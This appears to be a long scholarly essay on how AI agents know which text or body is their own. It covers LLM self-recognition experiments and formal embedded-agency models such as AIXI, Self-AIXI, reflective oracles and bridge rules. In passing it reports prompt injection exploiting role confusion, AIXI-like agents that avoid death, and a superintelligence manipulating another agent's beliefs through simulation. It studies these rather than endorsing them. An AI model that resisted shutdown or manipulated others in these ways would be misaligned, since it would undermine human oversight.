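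Some models did better when they had to pick their own program from a pair. GPT-5 chose correctly 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but its programs are much longer than Grok's, and always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84% against DeepSeek-V3, whose programs are short, and only 31.5% against GPT-5. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Most of the models seem to have picked whichever program was longer and better documented as their own.

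The results for prose are mixed. Barkhordar and Thapa mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models did hardly better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a text.

The text can still contain signs of its author. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a classifier that could attribute most of the programs even after they removed comments and standardised names. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) report in *LLM Self-Recognition* that a model's internal activity while it reads a text also carries such signs. They could identify the source more than 98% of the time by adding a hidden pattern during writing. In both cases, though, researchers extracted the information with a separate detector. A model that can't use this information when asked about authorship has little practical ability to recognise its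 own writing.

### Separating label from origin

Li's models often claimed text that was labelled as theirs but that they had not written. Barkhordar and Thapa's models mostly failed to recognise their own text when it did not carry their label. Together these results suggest that models track how text is labelled more than whether they produced it, although the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

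Asvin G. and Lindsey come closest to varying both label and origin in one experiment. They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers from itself and four other models, with an Assistant header, a User header or no header, and measured the *entropy* of its next-token predictions, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Entropy was lowest for the model's own answers under every format, and the Assistant header lowered it further, so both origin and label had an effect. But part of the effect of origin seems to come from *surprise*, meaning how improbable the model found each token it read. The model might respond the same way to another author's text if it were equally unsurprising, which one could check by choosing other models' answers with the same average surprise as its own.

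Surprise also can't explain the model's explicit reports about inserted text. When Asvin G. and Lindsey swapped only the part of the stored states that represents surprise and entropy, the reports did not change. Swapping only the rest changed them as much as swapping everything.

An extension of Lindsey's "bread" experiment would separate the effects of the label, the word's origin and the model's earlier states. The experimenter would inject "bread" while the model reads the sentence, and the model would then say "bread" itself. The experimenter would ask whether it meant to say the word. In one version, the model's stored states would remain in place. In the other, the experimenter would delete them and have the model reread the transcript without the injection. The header would be "Assistant" in both versions.

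| Who chose "bread" | Earlier states contain the injection | Answer if the model tracks the label | Answer if it tracks origin | Answer if it tracks earlier states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Meant it | Meant it | Meant it |
| Model | No, deleted | Meant it | Meant it | Accident |
| Experimenter | Yes | Meant it | Accident | Meant it |
| Experimenter | No | Meant it | Accident | Accident |

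Lindsey's results cover the two rows where the experimenter chose the word, and they fit the last column best. Testing the second row would show whether a model also disowns a word it produced itself.

The most likely explanation for the conflict with Li's results is that models rely on the header unless the words seem out of place. Little in Li's neutral descriptions conflicted with the header, whereas "bread" was out of place after an unrelated sentence. Style may even override the header. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking can follow a text's style instead of its labelled role.

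A model would need information from outside the text to track where each token actually came from. The harness has this information, so it could flag each token as taken from the model's predictions or from elsewhere, much as an operating system can give a process its own ID number. The flag would still be a label, but the harness would set it according to the token's actual origin, and no user or developer could change it by typing under an Assistant header.

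## AIXI and agents whose boundary is given in advance

In a chat model, the harness marks which tokens count as the model's own, and it can mark them wrongly. Theories of ideal agents usually rule out such errors by assuming a *Cartesian boundary*, a division between agent and environment that only actions and observations cross. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but its definition is short enough to show where the agent appears in it.

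### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent outputs an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a *percept* *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ. The *history* *h* is the record *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂… of everything so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) of each percept after a history and an action. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out a definition that comes to this:

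1. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. Each starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an extra bit halves the weight.
2. After each percept, AIXI multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, and then rescales the weights.
3. It predicts the next percept with the weighted average ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) = Σ *w*_ν(*h*) ν(*e* | *h*, *a*).
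4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will also take the best action at every later step.

If AIXI plans up to step *m*, the fourth part amounts to finding the *a*ₜ that achieves

max_*a*ₜ Σ_*e*ₜ … max_*a*ₘ Σ_*e*ₘ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) ξ(*e*ₜ…*e*ₘ | *h*, *a*ₜ…*a*ₘ).

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, 0 or 1, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. In one environment, with a 3-bit program, the reward equals the button pressed. In another, with a 4-bit program, the reward is a coin flip. The starting weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the first environment. AIXI presses 1 and gets a reward of 1, which had probability 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second, so the odds become 4 to 1. If there were no other environments, pressing 1 again would bring a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ =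 0.9, and pressing 0 would bring one with probability 0.1.

### An action slot without a self-symbol

The agent appears in this definition only as the source of the *a* entries in the history. AIXI never has to work out which events are its actions, because the definition puts them at every other position in the history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her.

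AIXI can still learn which body it controls. If robot A's controller could run AIXI, some of the programs it weighs would simulate the warehouse, pass each action to the wheels of one simulated robot and return the view from that robot's camera. Such a program needs a *bridge rule* that specifies which simulated events are the actions and percepts. A program that sent the actions to B's wheels would soon predict the wrong pictures, and AIXI would give it less weight. AIXI would therefore find A's body by contingency, much as Nico found its arm.

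This probably does not count as causal anchoring. One cable does carry *a*ₜ to A's wheels and another brings back the camera's signal, but AIXI has no symbol for itself whose referent these causal relations could fix. If a technician again swaps the motor cables of A and B, AIXI has no entry like "SELF is leaking oil" that would still be about A. Programs that send the actions to B's wheels gain weight, and their predictions are correct. AIXI has not made a mistake about itself, because it had no belief about itself.

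A defender of anchoring could point out that a 1 in the seventeenth action position of the record means that this machine output 1 at step 17, and that the record's location determines which machine that is. That seems right, but the machine is then an unarticulated constituent of the record, as A was when its controller sent "forward" down a private line. A label inside one of the simulations, such as "the robot that *a*ₜ moves", comes closer to a self-symbol, but it is a description that would fit a second robot wired to the same commands equally well. So AIXI has the two causal routes that an input link and an output link would use, but it has no self-symbol for those links to anchor.

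### The falling anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Anvil Problem* quotes, objected that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can't represent an outside event changing how it computes. Its planning formula includes the later maximization steps whatever the anvil does, so AIXI plans as if it will still be choosing the best action afterwards. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), AIXI instead chooses among whole policies, each scored by its reward in every environment. That version also assumes that the machine will go on carrying out the chosen policy.

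Martin and colleagues found something in AIXI's mathematics that resembles a belief about its own death. The probabilities that an environment gives to the possible percepts may add up to less than 1, because a program can run forever without producing the next percept. They interpret the missing part,

*L* = 1 − Σ ν(*e* | *h*, *a*),

as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If the percepts' probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will therefore try to avoid death. If the same rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0, it will seek death.

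AIXI becomes overconfident about its safety as it survives. Each step it survives cuts the weight of an environment with a 10% risk of death per step by a tenth relative to a safe environment. After 50 steps, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of that relative weight remains. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual history goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. Its estimate may stay high for actions it hasn't tried. More generally, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but usually not of those it doesn't take.

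AIXI can represent its percepts coming to an end, but it can't represent that a processor in A's casing chooses its actions and might choose differently if damaged. Suppose heat makes the processor miscalculate, so that it outputs and records "left" when the formula gives "right", while the camera keeps working. No environment that AIXI considers describes this fault, because each takes the actions as given.

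Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil, which might stop it from lifting the anvil. But according to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, even if it could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at the place where they are stored. The training would therefore have to cover each kind of damage, or AIXI would have to generalise from one kind to another without the idea that such damage can corrupt its memories.

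*Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that redefining AIXI's behaviour after actions it would not have chosen might be enough in practice. In the usual definition, AIXI treats the recorded "left" as one more action, and actions never change the weights. In the alternative, it ignores the record and works out from its percepts that it would have chosen "right", while the camera shows that the robot went left. AIXI can then learn that such mismatches happen when the casing is hot or when engineers interfere with the processor, and it might avoid an anvil because it would cause far worse interference. It still couldn't represent its choices as depending on the processor.

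### What the channels leave open

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) examine how much an agent could learn about its world from its actions and observations alone. Their practical aim is to build efficient simulations for testing AI systems before release. They define an *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. A world model is any process with hidden states that produces the interface. Many different processes produce the same interface, and no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart from its own actions and observations.

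Rosas and colleagues simplify a world model by *bisimulation*, which merges two states if every action gives them the same probabilities of outcomes and of moving to each merged group of states. Suppose a robot's battery is charged or flat, and its controller is in its casing or in an office connected by radio, which gives four states. The command "forward" moves the robot if the battery is charged, and each trip has a 10% chance of draining it. If the controller's location affects neither the trips nor the battery, the four states merge into two, and the model no longer includes the controller's location.

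Rosas and colleagues also build a model, called the *ε-transducer*, directly from the interface. They put two histories in the same state if every future course of action has the same outcome probabilities after both. They prove that every world model an agent could compute from its past reduces to the ε-transducer, which is therefore the limit of what the agent can learn about the consequences of its actions.

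In the example, dropping an anvil on the casing might reveal where the controller is, since the controller would survive to receive the next percept only if it were in the office.

The interface also doesn't specify where the actions come from. It gives the probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, whatever produced the sequence. If overheating makes a controller choose badly, the interface need not change. To cover such a fault, a model has to predict the actions as well as the outcomes.

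### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of doing this. Their *joint AIXI* uses a single mixture, ξ_U, to predict the whole sequence *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…, as if the same laws generated both actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

In AIXI, only percepts change the weights of the hypotheses, but in joint AIXI actions change them too. When joint AIXI evaluates an action *a* after a history *h*, it gives each hypothesis ν a weight proportional to *w*_ν × ν(*ha*), where ν(*ha*) includes the probability that ν assigns to *a*.

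Suppose an agent can press button 0 or button 1 and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, it presses button 1 with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward. Under the second, it presses button 1 with probability 0.1 and never gets a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI, which would ignore the predictions about which button it presses, would be indifferent. For joint AIXI, pressing button 1 is evidence for the first hypothesis, so the probability of a reward is 0.9 if it presses button 1 and 0.1 if it presses button 0. Wyeth and Hutter classify this as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action that would be the best news about the world.

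Joint AIXI can consider a warehouse in which an anvil could crush the processor that produces its actions, but this may not protect it. Suppose that under one such hypothesis, the crushed processor outputs only 0. To plan for the time after the anvil falls, joint AIXI works out what would follow from each possible action, including 1. The hypothesis rules out an output of 1, so when joint AIXI evaluates that action, it excludes the hypothesis and considers only those in which the anvil does less harm.

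### An environment that echoes the last action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a simple environment where the action is 0 or 1 and the percept is just a reward equal to the last action. A person would notice the pattern after a few steps. But using a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct reward is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount were 0.01, then after 500 such steps the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of correct rewards would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it would keep falling toward zero.

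AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way. It contains the echo environment with some starting weight, say 1/8, and that environment gives every correct echo probability 1 whatever the actions are. The mixture therefore gives a run of correct echoes of any length a probability of at least 1/8. In joint AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis that predicts the echoes perfectly must also predict the actions, and it can lose weight by predicting them badly.

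No program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter still consider such sequences because agents in the AIXI family are harder to compute than any of their own hypotheses, so an agent's real actions come from a process that none of its hypotheses describes. It is hard to prove anything useful about those actions, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as the choices of an adversary.

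The positive result depends on *normalisation*, which divides each possible next symbol's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all possible next symbols. In every computable deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions an adversary picks.

The echo environment is one of these, so the two theorems together show that the unnormalised mixture goes wrong by leaving probability for there being no further percept, not by continuing to expect the wrong echo. For example, it might give 0.7 to the correct echo, 0.001 to the wrong one and the missing 0.299 to no further percept. Normalisation raises the probability of the correct echo to 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation of missing probability, the unnormalised agent would always give itself a substantial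 chance of dying at the next step.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions. It might never choose the sequence that defeats its predictions. But predicting the percepts that follow its actual actions doesn't guarantee that it chooses good ones, and neither theorem implies that it learns to predict its own choices.

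### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave an AIXI-like agent an explicit model of its own behaviour. The agent, *Self-AIXI*, has a mixture ξ over environments and a separate mixture ζ over the policies it might be following. It updates ζ from its actions just as it updates ξ from its percepts. For each available action, it works out the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

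Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 if the robot later turns right and −20 if it turns left, while a detour is worth 6. AIXI assumes it will turn right, so it takes the shortcut. If ζ gives a right turn a probability of 0.8, Self-AIXI values the shortcut at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it takes the detour.

Each choice becomes part of the history, so ζ can learn to predict the improvements that Self-AIXI makes. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if the policies in ζ include the one it follows. The proof also assumes a condition on Self-AIXI's behaviour after unusual histories, which they find plausible but don't prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticises the proof for relying on unjustified assumptions. It suggests having Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability ε, which allows a proof of near-optimal behaviour without those assumptions.

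Self-AIXI can learn how it tends to act, but it can't learn which part of the world produces its actions. Its two mixtures are independent, so discovering that it often turns left doesn't change its beliefs about the warehouse, or even its predictions about robot B, which runs the same program.

### Reflective oracles

The requirement that ζ include Self-AIXI's own policy is hard to meet. An agent that plans with a mixture is usually harder to compute than anything in the mixture, and adding the agent to the mixture changes the mixture's predictions, which may change the agent. Self-reference can also lead to contradiction, as with a program D that queries whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

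A *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above *q*. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals *q*, in which case it may answer at random. For D, let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

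- If 1 − *x* were above ½, the oracle would have to say "yes". Then *x* = 1, and D would never output 1.
- If 1 − *x* were below ½, the oracle would have to say "no". Then *x* = 0, and D would always output 1.
- The only consistent value is *x* = ½. The oracle answers at random, and D outputs 1 half the time.

No program can compute such an oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach its answers. Nobody can tell how close a given guess is. The oracle's random answers remove enough information that it can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

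*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents with beliefs about that class. This class allows Self-AIXI to have consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Reflective AIXI* applies the same idea to environments, so an agent's environment can contain other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but point out that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own machinery.

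A reflective AIXI in robot A could therefore model a warehouse where two machines run its program, and predict both. It could use the oracle to learn what the program does, but not which of the two machines it is. If the two machines' cameras produce different percepts, it can use the percepts it receives to work out which camera feeds it. If the percepts are the same, it can't tell which machine it is, just as neither of Lewis's two gods knows which god he is.

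### Universes with an agent inside

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with a class of hypotheses wide enough to include the agent. Each hypothesis, called a *universe*, gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. The mixture of universes therefore contains a *self-model*, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept. If the true universe is in the class, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The paper shows how to meet that condition with reflective oracles or with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor.

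Both models share one set of weights, so the agent's actions are evidence about everything else, including other agents. This matters in the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, where two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to its twin making the same choice, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and that of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the twin's choice as fixed would defect, since defecting scores higher whichever choice the twin makes.

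An agent can start out believing that other agents are similar to it without a designer adding that belief. A program that describes a universe with two copies of one agent can use the same code twice, so it is shorter and starts with a higher weight than a program that describes two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such weights the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

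But the agent still doesn't have to find itself. Each universe gives the history from the viewpoint of one agent, the *ego-agent*, whose moves fill the action positions. In a game with two players, the theorist picks which player is the ego-agent. One universe might simulate the warehouse and take the actions from the processor in A's casing, while another takes them from the processor in B's. Giving more weight to the first would come close to believing that the agent is in A. But the convergence theorem only concerns the probabilities of actions and percepts. If both universes give the same probabilities, no amount of experience favours either universe.

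| Agent | What it learns about its own policy | What it learns about which part of the world it is |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Nothing | Which body obeys its actions |
| Joint AIXI | Possibly something, but without a guarantee | Which body obeys its actions, and possibly what produces them |
| Self-AIXI | What it tends to do, if ζ includes its policy | Which body obeys its actions |
| Reflective AIXI | What its program does, by asking the oracle | Which body obeys its actions, even among agents like itself |
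| Embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues | What it tends to do, if the true universe is in its class | Which body obeys its actions, and possibly what produces them |

The entries in the last column hold only where the alternatives lead to different percepts or actions. Each of the five agents also starts with a sequence in which the theorist has already marked the actions as the agent's. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring drop this assumption in *space-time embedded intelligence* by making the agent part of the environment's computation.

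## Agents that must find themselves inside the world they model

An agent that is part of its environment has no reserved place for its actions. A complete physical description of a warehouse includes wheels, wires and pixels without marking any of them as the agent's, so something else has to connect the agent to a part of the world it models. Researchers have proposed connecting them through a rule that translates physical events into the agent's inputs, a starting position in the world's memory, the running of the agent's source code, or the logical consequences of its choices.

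### Two candidate cameras

The approach closest to AIXI uses bridge rules. A hypothesis has two parts, a physical description of the world and a bridge rule that specifies which physical events are the agent's inputs. Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares have written about bridge rules in connection with *naturalised induction*, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

Suppose the program in robot A's controller has a correct model of the warehouse, including the cameras on A and B, but doesn't know which camera supplies its input. At each step, that input is either light or dark.

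| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's camera, according to the model | light | dark | light | light | dark |
| B's camera, according to the model | light | light | light | dark | dark |
| The program's input | light | dark | light | light | dark |

Suppose also that noise flips one input in ten. The rule for A's camera gives this record a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The rule for B's camera gives it 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.0073, so the likelihood ratio is 81 to 1 for A's camera. But B's camera may be easier to describe, perhaps because it is nearest the door. If its rule is 3 bits shorter, it starts with odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. After five steps the odds are 81 to 8 for A's camera, a probability of about 91%. If the two cameras always showed the same scene, the odds would stay at 8 to 1 for B's camera, which is the wrong one.

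Both hypotheses describe the same warehouse. Like two of Lewis's centred worlds, they differ only in where they put the agent.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger doubts that an agent could drop the bridge rule even if it understood itself completely in physical terms and its beliefs matched the world perfectly. An agent with no incoming information would have only memories that never change, and an agent with no beliefs to update would remember and expect nothing. An agent with both but no rule connecting them would collect data and throw it away. Bensinger adds that a complete rule should also cover the physical conditions under which the agent receives no data because it is dead or unconscious.

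A bridge rule is a description that a causal link makes true or false. "My input comes from A's camera" is true if a cable runs from that camera to this program's memory. The rule can't explain what "my input" stands for. The cable delivers the input, so the program never has to look for it among the events of the warehouse. Bridge rules therefore identify where the input comes from, but they assume the input link.

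Bridge rules may also take many bits to specify. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) point out that modern physics gives no observer a special position. A bridge rule must therefore translate something like a quantum wavefunction into the pixels of one particular camera, and the agent's actions into signals to one particular set of motors. They suspect that specifying this translation takes more bits than specifying the laws of physics. Connecting the inputs to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as connecting them to a robot, so the agent initially finds the two equally plausible.

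Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learning methods can slow down much faster than the length of a bridge rule grows, even if the agent makes only a limited number of wrong predictions before it learns the rule. An agent guessing a password, for example, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of digits. They also object that bridge rules give some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. "The laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly longer than the ordinary hypothesis, so the agent would be quite unsure what happens when someone throws a towel over its camera.

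Someone could exploit the preference for short rules. In Kosoy and Appel's scenario, a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe simulates another agent's surroundings and arranges for the simulated inputs to have a very simple bridge rule. The other agent then becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. If it is really in a warehouse, this belief is false because its inputs come through a cable from a real camera.

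### A string of bits on the environment's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build their model in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can rewrite both, while an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. They then remove the outside machine, so the environment runs the code too. They picture the environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and the agent is now only a string of bits on one of those tapes.

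Let π₁ be the bits that programmers write at the start, up to some maximum length. Let πₜ be the contents at step *t* of whatever part of the environment the theory uses to score the agent. If ρ gives the environment's probabilities, *u* is the utility and γₜ is the weight of step *t*, then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value. Neither actions nor observations appear in the formula.

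Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and the utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives. *Gliders*, which are patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose the chance of this is 20% at each step, so that the heart lasts 5 steps on average. If a different starting square includes a barrier that lowers the chance to 5%, the average rises to 20 steps, and the formula gives that square a higher value as long as later steps don't count for much less than earlier ones.

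The bits identify which part of the world is the agent only at the start. Once the agent and the environment interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, and the heart may drift from its original cells. Whether the agent is still alive then depends on the utility function. If *u* follows the pattern, an agent that has drifted ten cells to the left is alive, but if *u* depends on the original cells, it is dead. The agent's own code need not contain *u*, so the answer may depend entirely on whoever wrote the formula. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, and suggest π₁, *u* and the weights γ as possible answers without choosing one.

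In the warehouse, π₁ would be the program that engineers copied into A's memory. A and B then start as different sets of bits, even if the bits encode the same program. But SELF is a word somewhere in those bits, and the formula doesn't determine whether it stands for the bits, the chip that holds them or the robot. The best agent may not use such a word. Orseau and Ring note that it will deal with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its value. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

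Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive an interface between agent and environment from a model of this kind. In the Game of Life, the next state of a 3 × 3 block depends only on the block itself and the 16 cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surrounding cells that determine a system's next internal state are exactly its input cells, the system is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations and acts on an environment it can only partly see. A boundary therefore need not be added to the world separately. But the modeller still has to pick out the agent's cells, because every finite block, even one made of empty cells, has a ring of cells around it that helps determine its next state.

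### Looking for where the source code runs

Kosoy and Appel replace the bridge to pixels and motors with the more abstract question of which programs the universe runs. Let *G* be the agent's source code and *h* a history of actions and observations. If some part of the universe runs *G* on *h*, the agent exists there and has experienced *h*. A clump of dust doesn't run *G*, so the agent no longer has to rule it out by experience.

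The agent can obtain G by the method of a quine, but it also needs a way to tell whether a physical world runs a given program. It can test this by considering what physical state the world would be in for each possible output of the program. If the state would differ depending on the output, the world must be computing the output in some way; otherwise, there is no reason to think that the world runs the program.

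For a program with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, Kosoy and Appel show that the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 1 − *d*. Here *d* is the *total variation distance* between the probability distributions over physical states that result from the two outputs. To calculate it, take the absolute difference between the two probabilities of each state, add these differences up, and halve the sum.

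Suppose the program is G on the history *h*, and 1 means "forward". The robot at bay 4 moves with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The distance between these two distributions is ½(|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7, so there is at most a 30% chance that the world doesn't run G on *h*. If the robot moves half the time whatever the output, the distance is 0, and the program may not be running.

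The test can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world could always reveal small features that depend on further computations.

It also requires the agent to be uncertain about outputs in a particular way, without assigning them definite probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and *infra-Bayesian* theories represent it by sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. With ordinary probabilities, the test would give the useless result that, more or less, every program is always running. (The same would be true of a sum such as 2 + 2, whose answer the agent already knows.)

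This approach does not clearly link the agent to its inputs. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, the agent can use a computer, and its history may record what a program returned. Kosoy has suggested that for an agent to exist somewhere, the universe must run both the agent's source code and the computations that the agent's history reports. But she adds that this condition may be too weak, because it doesn't seem to establish a causal relation between those computations and the agent's observations.

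Suppose A's memory records that a route-finding program returned the number 7. The universe runs that program, but only on a computer in another city, and the 7 in A's memory comes from a faulty chip. The condition holds even though nothing connects the computation to the record. An engineer would say A has no genuine result from the program.

Kosoy and Appel deal with false memories in a similar way. They hold the agent responsible for its action on a history only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of that history. If a technician starts A with an invented record of a hundred steps, the action that follows doesn't count as the agent's choice. However, the rule doesn't require the machine in A's casing to have run G on those earlier parts. If B had lived through the record before the technician copied it into A, the record would pass as a real memory.

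### Control through a shared computation

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives up the search for a single location. His agent has its source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensor data. It treats the universe as a program P that runs S as a subroutine. When it receives X, it

1. looks for every place where P calls S with the input X,
2. works out what would follow if S returned each possible output, and
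3. returns the output whose consequences it prefers.

S's output also has consequences wherever P runs a different subroutine that always gives the same output. This approach became known as *updateless decision theory* because the agent never explicitly updates its probabilities on X. Bensinger says it is the only candidate he knows of for doing without bridge hypotheses, but that he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

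Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) illustrates the idea with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can also take an open box containing 1,000. In Nesov's version, the program for the world calls `agent()` for the choice and `agent2()` for the prediction. The two have different code but are known to give the same output.

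If the agent looks only for its own code, it will treat the prediction as fixed and conclude that taking both boxes is worth an extra 1,000. If it works out that the two programs agree, it can prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Nesov, who describes the agent as initially "nowhere and everywhere", therefore thinks it should reconstruct how the outcome depends on its choice, because an explicit statement of that dependence may omit some of the places where the choice matters.

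This differs from the way robot A's commands control its wheels. Suppose the warehouse office runs a program that reliably predicts A's turns. If a technician forces A's command to "left", A turns left, but the office's prediction stays the same. A's command therefore doesn't causally control the prediction, although A's program controls it in Nesov's sense.

Logical control is a poor guide to what SELF stands for. A's program may control both the robot and the office's prediction, but "SELF is leaking oil" makes sense only if SELF stands for the robot, because neither the prediction nor the program, as a mathematical object, can leak oil. Wei Dai's agent can do without that sentence. It needs to know only that if S returns "repair" on the input X, the robot at bay 4 will drive to the repair bay.

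The input link also matters inside X. A and B run the same S, but A's gauge reports a leak and B's doesn't, so P calls S with the "leaking" input only in A. The reading serves the same purpose as the extra input *s* that the robots needed to use their shared map, but only because A's gauge sends its readings to A's memory.

Wei Dai also leaves the hardest part of the method unspecified. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" is supposed to work out what depends on the agent's output, and Dai says that handling uncertainty about mathematics is an open problem.

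| Proposal | What connects the agent to the world | What the theorist supplies | How it separates A from B if they run the same program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge rules | A rule from physical events to inputs | A stream of inputs already marked as the agent's | By what their cameras show |
| Space-time embedding | The bits that the agent starts as | The choice of those bits | By where the bits are |
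| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | The running of its source code | The source code | By their histories |
| Updateless decision theory | Everything that depends on its output | The source code and the possible world programs | By their inputs |

### A test for agents that adapt

Each of these proposals starts from something that already belongs to the agent. An outside observer who has only a causal model of the warehouse would need a test for finding agents in it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer one in *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

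Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left.

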